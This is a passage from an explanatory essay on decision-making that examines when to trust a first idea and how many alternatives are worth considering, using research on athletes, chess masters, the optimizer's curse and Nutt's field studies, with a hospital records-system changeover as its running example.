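Hepler's experiment, with 72 people watching basketball clips, only partly matched the handball result. People chose their first option on 70 per cent of trials, and earlier options were again better than later ones. But they would not have done better on average by thinking of only one option. Those who took their first option decided faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were no better. In a later basketball experiment, reported in *Decision-making in sport under mental and physical stress*, 112 people did mental arithmetic, ran on a treadmill or just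 counted before watching each clip. The stress made no difference to how often they took their first option or how well they chose.

Children also tend to choose the first option they think of. In *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, 97 children aged 6 to 13 watched football clips, thought of 2.21 options on average and chose the first in 74 per cent of cases. When they had less time, they thought of fewer but better options and made better decisions. *Linking self-efficacy and decision-making processes in developing soccer players* (2018) also found that time pressure improved players' decisions. Yet the older children in the first study thought of more options than the younger ones and made better decisions, so a short list is not in itself a sign of skill.

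All these players had to come up with extra options on their own while looking at the same frozen picture, so it isn't surprising that a player's fourth idea was worse than the first. A committee that calls its old supplier, or calls a hospital that has already changed systems, gets ideas from people who know different things. The sport studies are a good reason not to press one expert for more ideas, but they have little bearing on whether to ask someone else.

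### Chess masters with fifteen seconds and with four more minutes

Chess players can use extra time to calculate what would follow from each move, but handball players looking at a frozen picture can hardly do this. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) gave 34 chess players four positions each. The players had 15 seconds to write down the best move, another 45 seconds to list other moves worth considering, and four more minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program much stronger than any human, scored the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

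Across all players, the average score rose from 3.05 for fast moves to 3.36 for slow ones. The two weaker groups improved with more time, but the ten masters, whose ratings averaged 2,506, did not. Only the masters listed a first move that was reliably better than their second and third. Contrary to what Medvegy and colleagues had predicted, the masters listed slightly more moves than the weaker players, although the difference could be due to chance. Extra time mattered mainly in the two positions that depended on exact calculation.

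This is modest evidence that masters can stop early. The difference between the groups in how much they gained from extra time fell short of significance (p = 0.07), and with only ten masters and four positions, the analysis could easily have missed a small gain. Fifteen seconds may also be long enough for a master to reject an idea or two before writing down a good move, since the grandmasters in the fixation experiments needed about half that time to get past the familiar mate.

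In 1995 Klein and three co-workers reported that skilled chess players think of good moves first, which counts in favour of quick choices. A 2012 study by Moxley and co-workers seems to contradict this, because both its stronger and weaker players chose better moves when they had longer to think. Medvegy and colleagues point out that Moxley's stronger group had an average rating of 2,194, close to the 2,227 of their own middle group, which also chose better moves with more time. Moxley's result therefore agrees with theirs. Strong tournament players still benefit from thinking longer, and only players well above them seem not to.

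That sets a high bar. Few managers have practised any one decision as often as a player rated 2,200 has practised choosing a move.

### Why good first ideas fail in unusual cases

Masters' first moves are very good, yet most of the masters in the fixation experiments missed a simple win. Morris, Phillips and colleagues offer a convincing explanation in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They argue that options come to mind according to how good they have been in the past, across all sorts of situations, and that only then do people judge how well each one suits the current situation. An option that has seldom been useful may therefore never come to mind, even when it is the best one available.

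In the first of nine experiments, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had crossed their minds. The 185 people in the analysis rated each food on how much they liked it in general and how well it suited that evening. Of these foods, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for general liking and 49 per cent for suitability. People had thought mostly of their favourite dinners and then looked for one they could eat.

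This is usually a sensible way to think. In simulations with 1,000 possible actions, Morris and colleagues found that considering a single option was best when past value predicted present value perfectly. When the prediction was imperfect, the best number was between 2 and 12. Each option their simulated decision makers examined took time they could have used for other choices, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a committee with one decision to make. But the results show that considering a second option can help even when people remember fairly well what has worked before.

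The same explanation fits the chess players and the officer on the overpass. Smothered mate and a standard harness are nearly always the right things to think of first. But the researchers chose the rare positions in which the usual answer was second best, and the woman happened to be hanging face down. An expert can therefore have excellent first ideas on average and still miss something simple in an unusual case.

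### Two conditions for trusting a first idea

Daniel Kahneman had good reason to distrust confident first impressions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt sure how the person would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the forecasts were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. Klein had begun by studying fire commanders whose first ideas worked. He and Kahneman expected to disagree, but they spent several years trying to work out when first impressions can be trusted, and published a joint answer in 2009.

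Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The first is a regular environment, where observable signs reliably predict what happens next. A building usually shows some sign before it collapses, but public information about a company gives almost no indication of whether its shares will rise, because the price already reflects it. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players often lose good bets, but good bets make money over time.

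The second condition is a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

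Feeling confident doesn't mean the two conditions are met. Kahneman and Klein argue that a skilled hunch and a lucky guess feel the same. People can also be skilled at some parts of a job and not others. For example, an auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

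High-stakes decisions do badly on this test, mostly because of the second condition. In the table below, the judgments on shares, hiring and political forecasts follow Kahneman and Klein, and the others come from applying their conditions to cases already described.

| Decision | Is the environment regular? | Has the person practised with quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| How to fight a fire in an ordinary house | Yes | Yes |
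| How to fight the pumping-station fire | Yes | No, although the consultants had met such fires |
| Which shares to buy | Hardly at all | Plenty of practice, but almost nothing to learn from it |
| Whom to hire for a senior post | Weakly | Some practice, slow feedback, and none on the people turned down |
| What a foreign government will do in ten years | Hardly at all | No, because feedback is late and ambiguous |
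| How to change a hospital's records system | Partly | Rarely at the hospital, often at the supplier |

Failing the test is a reason to distrust the first plan, but searching for alternatives won't necessarily help. Someone who cannot tell good share purchases from bad ones gains little by listing five of them. When the signs are weak but many similar past cases exist, a simple formula is often more accurate than an expert because it applies the signs consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. For one-off decisions there may be no formula, but past cases can still show how often each kind of plan has failed.

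### A rule for when to search

These findings support the following rule, though researchers have not tested it as a whole. The decision-maker answers the questions in order.

1. Would a delay do more damage than a poor choice? If so, imagine the first plan through to the end, fix whatever fails, and act.
2. Would a poor choice cost little, or be cheap to undo? If so, take the first plan and watch what happens.
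3. Has the person behind the plan made this kind of decision many times, in conditions like these, and soon learned the results that matter most? If so, ask that person what is unusual about this case. If nothing important is, go ahead.
4. Otherwise, search before committing, and begin with somebody who could answer yes to the third question.

The third question is the easiest to get wrong, because people who lack the right experience often don't know it. It's better to ask how many times they have made this kind of decision, how recently, and what had happened a year later than to ask how confident they are. A surprise, such as a rehearsal that goes oddly, is a reason to go through the questions again.

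The hospital committee has nine months, and two weeks of searching would use about a twentieth of that, so delay is not yet the greater danger. A bad switch would be expensive and hard to undo. Whether to search therefore depends on the third question. The head of information technology may have been through two system changes, but that is not many, and she would also have needed to stay long enough to see slow effects such as longer emergency waiting times.

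The supplier's project manager may have managed dozens of changes and can probably be trusted on how to get through the weekend. But a manager who leaves for the next customer after a few weeks doesn't learn what happened on the wards later, and the supplier may have its own reasons for preferring a single date. So the committee should look for alternatives. It can ask staff at hospitals of a similar size that changed systems a year or more ago, some in one weekend and some in groups of wards, how the wards fared afterwards.

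By the same rule, the hospital should not search for alternatives in other parts of the project. The technicians who copy the patient records have probably moved data many times, and they will find their mistakes within hours in a trial run, so they can use the first method that occurs to them. And if the new system stops printing medicine labels on one ward at two in the morning, the ward sister who has worked through earlier breakdowns should switch to the paper forms without calling a meeting.

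## How much another alternative is worth

The hospital's committee has good reason to look for alternatives to the weekend switch, but every plan it investigates takes people away from testing and training. It can use simple arithmetic as a starting point for deciding how many plans to consider, though it can only guess at the numbers. Management researchers have also compared decisions made from one option with decisions made from several, and one popular result puts the benefit of having several options far above what the arithmetic allows.

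### The best of several plans

Suppose the committee could score each plan in points, covering money, staff time and harm to patients, that a point is worth £20,000 to the hospital, and that the scores of workable plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. If the committee takes the first plan it hears of, it can expect an average score. If it finds a second plan and knows what both are worth, it can take the better one. Two plans picked at random differ by 1.13s on average, so the better one beats the average by half of that, 0.56s. The best of three beats it by 0.85s, the best of four by 1.03s and the best of five by 1.16s. Each further plan adds less because the best one so far is harder to beat.

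In practice the committee has only estimates. Each estimate is the plan's true worth plus an error. If the errors have a standard deviation of e points, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), which is larger than s. The plan with the highest estimate leads partly because it is good and partly because its error was favourable. On average, only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of its lead is real. Multiplying this fraction by the standard deviation of the estimates gives s²/√(s² + e²), which replaces s in the figures above.

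Suppose plans differ by s = 10 points and the committee's errors are just as large, so the replacement figure is 7.07. Suppose also that a small team needs two weeks and £30,000, equivalent to 1.5 points, to work out each further plan well enough to judge it.

| Plans considered | Gain over an average plan if the committee knows true worth | Gain with errors of 10 points | Added by the last plan, with errors | Gain after paying for the extra plans, with errors |
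|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The third plan adds 2.0 points and costs 1.5, so it is worth having. The fourth adds only 1.3 and isn't worth having, so the committee should stop at three.

The number of plans worth generating depends on these figures. If plans and errors both had a standard deviation of 3 points, even a second plan would add only 1.2 points, and the committee should accept the first. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the committee should stop at two plans, because it could hardly tell a good plan from a bad one. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, it should go on to four.

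Judging the existing plans more accurately can also help more than adding another. With three plans, halving the errors from 10 points to 5 raises the gain from 6.0 to 7.6, while a fourth plan would raise it only to 7.3.

### Near-copies and weaker second ideas

The table assumes that the plans are independent and that later ones are as good as the first. Committees often break both assumptions.

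A second plan adds less if it resembles the first. A weekend switch in May and a weekend switch in June will probably succeed or fail for the same reasons, so their worth is highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.75 and the committee knows each plan's true worth, the gain from having two plans is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, so the second plan adds 2.8 points instead of 5.6. If the committee's estimates have errors of 10 points, the second plan adds 2.0 points instead of 4.0, provided that the errors for the two plans are as correlated as the plans' worth. If the errors are unrelated, it adds only 1.3 points, which is less than it costs.

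A list of five weekends for the same plan is worth much less than a list of five different plans. Some lists are even worse because someone has padded them with plans that nobody would choose. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs that officials liked to give a president several options on paper but only one real one.

Later ideas may also be worse than the first, as they were for the handball players. Suppose the second idea is on average 10 points worse, which is one standard deviation. It will still turn out better about 24 times in 100. But if the committee knows each plan's true worth, the expected gain from having the second idea falls from 5.6 points to 2.0. If its estimates have errors of 10 points, the gain is at most 0.8, and the committee should stick with its first plan.

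A gap that large is plausible when the committee presses one expert for a second idea, but less plausible when the idea comes from another hospital.

### Which plan to look into first

A committee can often list several possibilities easily, but finding out what each is worth takes much more work. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for doing this. In his model, each possibility is a closed box, and opening it costs c and reveals its worth, x. Each box has a number z, set so that the expected amount by which x exceeds z, counted as zero when x falls short, equals c. Someone who already had a plan worth exactly z would be indifferent to opening the box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest z, then the next highest, and to stop when the best plan found so far is worth more than the z of every unopened box.

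Suppose the weekend switch is worth 55 points. There is a one in five chance that the old supplier would agree to another year of support on terms that make that plan worth 80, and finding out would use up 2 points' worth of lawyers' and managers' time. For this plan, 0.2 × (80 − z) = 2, so z is 70. The value of moving the wards over in groups is less uncertain. It is equally likely to be 50 or 60, and investigating it would use up 1 point. Here 0.5 × (60 − z) = 1, so z is 58.

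The committee should therefore approach the old supplier first, although the supplier will probably refuse. If the supplier agrees, the committee has a plan worth 80 and can stop. If the supplier refuses, the committee should look into moving the wards in groups, because 58 is more than 55. On average it ends up with 59.2 points after costs, compared with 55 if it doesn't search. Investigating the safer plan first would give 59.0, so the order matters much less here than searching at all.

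Weitzman's rule assumes that investigating a plan reveals its true worth, that the plans are unrelated, and that none of them lapses while the committee looks at another. A supplier's offer that expires on Friday violates the last assumption. But even when these assumptions fail, a plan that is probably worse than the first can still be the best one to investigate if it has some chance of being much better and investigating it takes little time or money.

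### The winner looks better than it is

When the committee chooses the best of three plans in the table above, the winner's estimate is on average 12 points above that of an average plan, but its true worth is only 6 points above. The choice is still sensible, even though the plan will on average turn out worse than estimated.

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, and that the choice itself may be perfectly good. He compares it with the winner's curse in contract bidding, where the lowest bidder is likely to be the firm that most underestimated its costs, so it tends to lose money on the job.

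Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives, each worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate will, on average, expect 0.85 and get nothing.

The disappointment shrinks as the true differences between the alternatives grow, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures that came from a faulty simulation. When neighbouring alternatives are one error-width apart, people pick the best of the three 73 per cent of the time, and their average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At two error-widths they choose correctly 92 per cent of the time and the disappointment is 0.21, four times the original figure. So even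 people who nearly always choose the right plan should expect less from it than they estimated.

If the committee knows all its plans equally well, it should still choose the one that looks best despite the curse, but it should promise less than that plan's estimate. A budget based on the estimate will probably be too small. The curse also matters when the committee compares the winner with an option it knows well, such as carrying on as before, because the winner's estimate tends to be too optimistic and the familiar option's doesn't.

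It can also change the choice when the committee knows some plans better than others. Suppose it has studied the weekend switch closely and estimates, with errors of 5 points, that the plan is 8 points above average. It has only a rough idea of a plan to share another hospital's system, which it estimates, with errors of 20 points, to be 12 points above average. Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate back towards the average according to how unreliable it is. With s = 10, the weekend switch keeps four fifths of its lead, or 6.4 points, and the shared system keeps a fifth, or 2.4 points. The weekend switch is therefore the better choice, although its original estimate was lower.

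Longer lists make the disappointment larger. The winner of five plans looks 16.4 points above average but is really 8.2 above. A committee that chose from five plans would get a better result than one that chose from two, but would feel more let down. Studies that ask managers how satisfied they were can therefore be misleading about which decisions turned out better.

### What Nutt counted

The best-known field evidence on numbers of alternatives is Nutt's 1999 comparison, which found success rates of 70 per cent for decisions with several options and 56 per cent otherwise. An executive at each organisation proposed a decision, usually one they had made. Nutt interviewed the decision maker and a colleague separately about the steps they had taken, then wrote a summary and revised it until both accepted it. He left out cases where the accounts could not be reconciled or lacked detail.

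Two people other than the decision maker then told Nutt whether the organisation had used the decision and what they thought of it. He asked them again two years after the decision first took effect. This is better than having decision makers rate their own decisions. But the executives chose which decisions he saw, and the muddled cases he dropped may have included many failures.

Nutt's main measure of a decision's success was whether it stayed in use, so a merger succeeded if the companies completed it. Chip and Dan Heath's *Decisive* cites a study in which 83 per cent of mergers created no value for shareholders, yet many of those mergers would count as successes by this measure. Conversely, a company that rightly dropped a mistaken plan after a year would count as a failure.

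Popular accounts usually say that 71 per cent of leadership teams consider only one option, and that such decisions fail 52 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when teams consider several. The blog post *How more options can help make better decisions faster* is typical. The notes to the Heath brothers' *Decisive* (2013) trace the comparison of failure rates to a table in Nutt's 1993 article *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, which covered 168 decisions.

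The popular figures come from 168 decisions, fewer than the 356 in the 1999 article, and show a bigger gap, 20 percentage points instead of 14. Both gaps are uncertain. If 29 per cent of the 168 decisions had several options, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 points to 36. In the larger collection, where fewer than a fifth of the decisions had several options, it runs from about 2 to 26.

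The figures have also changed in the retelling. According to *How to Make a Big Decision* (The New York Times, 2018), people who considered one alternative judged their own decision a failure more than half the time, which a reader would take as a measure of regret rather than of continued use.

Nutt's 1993 summary does not mention the comparison between one option and several. It says that managers did best when they combined useful practices from several sources into one plan, which few did. Searching repeatedly, and using each round to learn what to ask for in the next, also worked well. The 1999 article reports a 100 per cent success rate for repeated searching, and the notes to *Decisive* repeat the figure but omit that it comes from nine decisions.

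### The "six times" claim

Chip Heath has also popularised a larger figure, from a technology firm whose leaders looked back at their old decisions. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Making great decisions*, he says that "hits" were six times as common when the leaders had considered two alternatives instead of one. Dan Heath gives the same figure in strategy+business' *Smarter Executive Decision Making Is Within Reach*.

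*Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (Gemünden and Hauschildt, 1985) covered 83 decisions that the top managers of one German firm, with 1,380 employees, made in a year and a half. The same management team rated the decisions eight years later. According to the notes to *Decisive*, the managers spent four four-hour sessions on the ratings and were hard on themselves. They rated 26 per cent of the decisions very good, 40 per cent satisfactory and 34 per cent poor.

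The paper's comparison differs slightly from the one the Heaths describe. According to a summary by the Japanese blogger nishio, every decision had two to four options, and the main comparison was between decisions with three options and those with two. The most likely explanation is that Gemünden and Hauschildt counted leaving things as they were as an option. A decision about whether to build a factory would then have two options, while the Heaths would say it had one.

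The effect looks larger when expressed as odds than as a share of decisions. According to the summary, the odds of a very good rating were 16.7 times as high with three options as with two. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they rise much faster than the chance itself. If, for illustration, 11 per cent of the two-option decisions and 68 per cent of the three-option decisions were very good, the share would be about six times as high with three options, and the odds about 17 times as high. So the six and the 16.7 could easily describe the same data.

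"Six times" is therefore a fair description of a large difference within one firm, but a poor forecast for anyone else. Managers gave only about 22 of the 83 decisions the top rating, so changing a few ratings would alter the ratio a lot. The study is also no evidence that more options are always better. The only four decisions with four options turned out worse than those with three. This may be because all four were highly complex problems, and four cases are too few to support a conclusion.

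### Several options at once, and the cost of looking

The model deducts 1.5 points for each extra plan, mostly for the time it takes. A 1989 study by Kathleen Eisenhardt of Stanford suggests that the real penalty may be smaller. She examined how the top teams of eight microcomputer firms made major decisions. The teams that decided fast considered more alternatives than the slow ones, and considered them at the same time. The slow teams tended to work on one alternative until it failed and only then look for another. The fast teams also used more information, and their firms tended to perform better.

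Comparing plans side by side might save time, partly because a plan's flaws are easier to see next to another plan. A team with a second plan ready also loses less when the first falls through, and its members have less reason to defend the first no matter what. Chip Heath told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) that having a single option slows people down because they waver over it or can't bear to give it up.

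But Eisenhardt studied only eight firms in one fast-moving industry, and the study was observational. Able teams may find it easy both to decide quickly and to think of alternatives. The result is still useful evidence against the assumption that a committee in a hurry must choose between speed and a second plan.

A committee that goes from one plan to three also has little reason to fear being paralysed by choice. In one experiment, shoppers offered 24 kinds of jam were less likely to buy any than shoppers offered six. But the notes to *Decisive* describe a later analysis of more than 50 papers, with over 5,000 participants, in which larger choices did not reliably make people less satisfied or less willing to choose. Most of the experiments compared about five options with 20 or more, so they tested much longer lists than a committee with three plans would face.

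### Whether the effects are too large

The arithmetic gives a prediction for Nutt's studies. Suppose that a decision succeeds when the plan's worth exceeds some threshold, and that 56 per cent of single plans exceed it, as in the 1999 article. The success rate with two plans then depends on how good the second plan is and how much it differs from the first. The figures below assume errors as large as the differences between plans.

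| Second plan | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| On average one standard deviation worse than the first | 59% |
| As good, but correlated 0.75 with the first | 64% |
| As good and unrelated | 72% |
| Nutt's finding, with several options | 70% |

The 14-point gap Nutt found is possible, but only under generous assumptions. In ordinary organisations, the second plan is often a variant of the first or a weaker idea, so one would expect the rate to rise by perhaps 3 to 8 points.

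Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, in *How Often Do Companies Make Right Decisions*, suppose that a company succeeds when its project beats that of its one big competitor. If each company considers one project, each wins half the time. If one company considers two and the other considers one, the first has two of the three projects and wins two thirds of the time. Those fractions are close to the popular figures. But the model assumes that a company always picks the better of its own projects, and it doesn't fit most of Nutt's cases. Only about a third of his organisations were private companies, and a hospital choosing a billing system isn't trying to beat a rival's.

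No such model can produce the sixfold figure, even if the committee judges perfectly. If each plan has the same chance of being very good, having two plans instead of one can at most double the chance that at least one of them is. Going from two unrelated plans to three can raise it by at most half. Most of the German result must therefore come from something other than picking from a longer list.

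The most obvious possible explanation is confounding, which means that something else differed between the decisions and affected both the number of options and the outcome. Well-run teams do many things differently. In the 1999 article, 96 per cent of decisions lasted two years when managers began by showing colleagues, with comparisons from respected organisations, why something had to change. This fell to 80 per cent when managers involved the people affected in planning, and 53 per cent when they only issued an order. These gaps are larger than the one between one option and several, and managers who do one of these things may well do the others. Heath and Heath report that Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony studied 1,048 business decisions and found that the way teams ran the discussion mattered six times as much as the quality of their analysis. This suggests that much besides the number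 of options may affect how decisions turn out.

Circumstances could mislead in the same way. Nutt's 1993 summary says that repeated searching worked well when the decision was of low importance, there was no hurry and the staff gave good support. These conditions make searching easier and success more likely. The 1993 finding is hard to reconcile with his later book, *Why Decisions Fail*, which says that the best practices work in any situation.

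The best defense of the field studies comes from the German firm, where one management team made all 83 decisions, so differences between good and bad teams cannot explain the result. According to the notes to *Decisive*, decisions with more options turned out better for both simple and complex problems. According to nishio's summary, the researchers found no significant link between the quality of a decision and the number of questions managers asked while discussing it. If having more options were merely a sign that managers had taken more care, we would expect the number of questions to be linked to quality too.

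Two distortions may hide part of the benefit of considering more options. First, managers may consider more options when a problem is hard, and hard problems turn out badly more often. Nutt's study of 317 decisions, *How decision makers evaluate alternatives and the influence of complexity* (1998), treated the number of alternatives as one measure of a decision's complexity. The second distortion is the optimizer's curse. Managers who chose from a longer list had higher hopes, so if they judged results against those hopes, they would have rated the better decisions too low.

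The model also lets a committee only choose one plan from a list, whereas real teams can build a new one from the parts. Nutt says that managers who had several options could combine their best features, and that the discarded options often suggested improvements to the one they kept. *Decisive* gives the example of HopeLab, an American non-profit that wanted a portable device to measure children's exercise. It hired five design firms to do only the first step, instead of choosing one firm from written proposals, and could then pick one design or merge several. A committee that uses its second plan to improve its first could gain more than the best-of-two estimate.

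Experiments can separate these explanations, because the researcher decides who gets several options. In an experiment cited in the notes to *Decisive*, Steven Dow and co-workers had some people design web advertisements several at a time and others one at a time, and the first group produced better results. Advertisements are very different from hospital records, but the finding shows that working on several ideas together can help even when the groups are equally able.

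The reply makes it likely that extra options do some good in real organisations, but it doesn't support the estimated size of the effect. The same German team made all the decisions, but the decisions themselves differed. A proposal with strong backing and plenty of money may have attracted a third option and succeeded for the same reasons. Managers may also bring only one option to a meeting when somebody powerful has already made up their mind, and then adding a second wouldn't change much.

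A planner is therefore safer relying on the arithmetic, and the field studies suggest that its answers aren't too optimistic. For the hospital, both support considering about two serious alternatives to the weekend switch. The committee should ask for a third and a fourth only if somebody has thought of a different kind of plan, or if one phone call would settle whether the plan is possible.

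## How to produce alternatives that differ from the first plan

The hospital's committee needs two or three serious alternatives to the weekend switch. Asking whether anyone has another idea probably won't produce them, because people who have just discussed one weekend tend to suggest another weekend. Six steps make a different kind of plan more likely. The committee:

1. discusses the problem before anyone proposes a solution
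2. lists its objectives
3. looks for options that serve one objective at a time
4. has members write down options separately before they talk
5. rules out the first plan and asks again
6. merges options that are nearly the same and drops any that nobody would choose

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, some much better than others. Nobody seems to have tested all six together.

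### Discuss the problem before proposing solutions

A group can settle on a plan without voting on it. The psychologist Norman Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, describes experiments with leaderless groups of three or four people. The researchers scored each proposed solution by subtracting the number of critical comments from the number of favourable ones. About 85 per cent of the time, the group chose the first solution to reach a score of 15, whatever its quality. Better solutions that came up later had little chance of serious attention.

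The score counts comments, not supporters, so one or two talkative members alone can push a plan past 15. At the hospital, the weekend switch may have passed 15 before the chief pharmacist spoke.

Maier wanted groups to separate finding ideas from judging them, and a one-line version of this has become popular advice. In the textbook *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the rule that nobody should propose a solution until the group has discussed the problem as thoroughly as it can. Yudkowsky's essay *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007) quoted Dawes and extended the rule to people thinking alone, advising them to put off guessing the answer, even if only for half a minute.

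Dawes illustrates the rule with one of Maier's role-playing exercises. Three assembly workers of differing ability rotate through three jobs, mainly because the ablest hates boredom. An efficiency expert says output would rise by 20 per cent if each instead stayed in the job that suited their ability. Groups without the rule immediately began arguing about productivity and boredom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find another arrangement, in which the two abler workers swap jobs and the least able keeps the easiest. This raises output by 19 per cent and still gives two of the workers some variety.

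Dawes doesn't say how much more likely, and admits to having no objective way to tell whether the rule helped in other groups that Dawes led. The exercise was also designed for a different purpose. According to Stratton (1992), in *An Effective Role-Playing Exercise for Teaching Requisite TQM Supervisory Attitudes/Behaviors*, Maier published it in 1952 to explore how workers' resistance to a change depends on how their supervisor handles it. Workers tend to object when supervisors try to sell a ready-made solution, but they usually cooperate and come up with better arrangements themselves when supervisors present the expert's figures as a problem to solve.

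Maier's own review also gives most of the credit to the leader. Solutions improved, and people accepted them more readily, when the leader took the group through the parts of the problem in order and held the group back from proposing answers. This is a way of running a whole meeting, so the experiments are no reason to expect success when a chair reads out Dawes's rule and then argues for the weekend switch. Yudkowsky cites no test of the rule on people thinking alone.

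The rule also has a drawback, because people learn about the problem from concrete proposals. When the pharmacist hears "one weekend" and replies that the pharmacy can't check every patient's drug list in two days, the committee learns about a requirement it might have missed. This committee also heard its first plan weeks ago, so it is too late to hold off. A reader's comment under *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* describes a workable compromise from a course in TRIZ, a problem-solving method. The course advised writing early solutions down, using them to examine the problem further, and continuing until there is enough information to judge them all.

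At the hospital, the planners spend half an hour on the problem alone and notice something they had missed while choosing a weekend. The old system will keep running after the supplier's support ends, so the wards won't lose their records that day, but the system will become less safe each month. The old and new systems could therefore overlap, and a plan that finishes a few weeks late might be acceptable.

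### List the objectives

Keeney (2021), one of the decision analysts behind *Smart Choices*, advises managers to define the decision, then identify all the objectives, and only then create alternatives. An objective is something people want to achieve by making the decision, such as keeping costs down or getting every drug dose right. Identifying all of them is harder than it sounds.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had thought of 6.0 objectives on average and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the list.

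Ticking a box is easy, and people may tick reasonable-sounding objectives that they don't care about when given a list of 28, so 7.6 is probably too high. The students' rankings are harder to explain this way. On average, students had left 1.4 of their five highest-ranked objectives off their own lists. If forgetting had nothing to do with importance, the figure would have been about 2.8, so people do tend to remember what matters most to them. But 71 per cent of the students had left out at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had left out the most important one. The researchers found a similar pattern among 12 executives at a large high-tech company.

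Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them which ones they had missed, and asked why. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had concentrated on a few aspects and ignored the rest, and another 36 per cent said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers then tested several remedies on more important decisions. People listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they were given the names of categories to fill in, or when they were challenged to add more and warned that important objectives were missing. Showing them a few sample objectives or giving the challenge without the warning helped less. This fits the students' own explanations. Once people have thought of one cost, other costs come easily, but they may need a push to think of anything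 else.

The hospital's chair can use both remedies in a quarter of an hour. Each member writes a list under five headings: patients, staff, money, security, and what happens if the plan goes wrong. When the pens stop moving, the chair says that such lists nearly always lack something important and asks for five more entries. The committee ends up with these objectives:

- keep drug orders and patient records accurate throughout the change
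- take as few extra hours as possible from staff
- spend as little as possible
- keep the wards off an unprotected system
- be able to go back if the new system fails

Nobody had written down the last one until the second round.

### Look for options one objective at a time

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people named fewer than half of the alternatives they later recognised as their own, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they named. The handball players' later ideas were worse than their first, probably because the players had met similar attacks hundreds of times, while most people make an important personal decision only a few times.

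In the other four studies, people used their objectives as prompts, which increased the number and quality of the alternatives they created.

*Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition* (Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon, 2003) describes an experiment that shows more closely how prompts work. The 120 students read about Carol, a young lawyer who turns down a senior partner's advances and then gets worse assignments and public criticism from him. They wrote down as many solutions as they could. Two groups were also given two conflicting objectives, which were to end the harassment and to keep a good relationship with the firm. One of these groups saw the objectives one at a time and listed solutions after each, and the other saw both at once. A third group saw neither objective.

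Students who saw the objectives one at a time produced the most solutions, the most kinds of solution, and the most solutions that served both objectives, although they never had to consider both together. Students who saw both at once produced no more solutions than students who saw no objectives, but fewer of their solutions achieved one objective at the expense of the other.

Part of the gain may have come from being asked again, whatever the prompt, because the group that saw the objectives one at a time was asked for solutions twice and the other groups only once. This hardly changes the advice for a committee, since going through the objectives one by one means asking for solutions several times anyway. Another limitation is that only two judges rated the quality of the solutions, all of which were for one imaginary problem.

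Studies disagree about who gains most from prompts. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that experience and prompts each improved people's alternatives. Prompts helped novices and experts alike, partly by making them consider more objectives. In a 1997 experiment by Butler and Scherer, prompts improved the quality of experts' solutions more than that of novices' solutions. In the later study by Butler and colleagues, students who enjoy hard thinking came up with more kinds of solution than other students when no objectives were shown, but not when objectives were given. None of these results suggests that an experienced head of information technology should skip the exercise.

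For the hospital, each objective taken alone leads somewhere different:

- Accuracy alone suggests running both systems side by side, so that an order missing from one shows up in the other.
- Saving staff time suggests moving one ward at a time, with the same small team of trainers going from ward to ward.
- Protecting the wards from an unsupported system suggests paying the old supplier to go on supporting it.
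- Spending little suggests one weekend, because the hospital then pays for two systems for the shortest time.
- Being able to go back suggests starting with the ward where a mistake would do the least harm.

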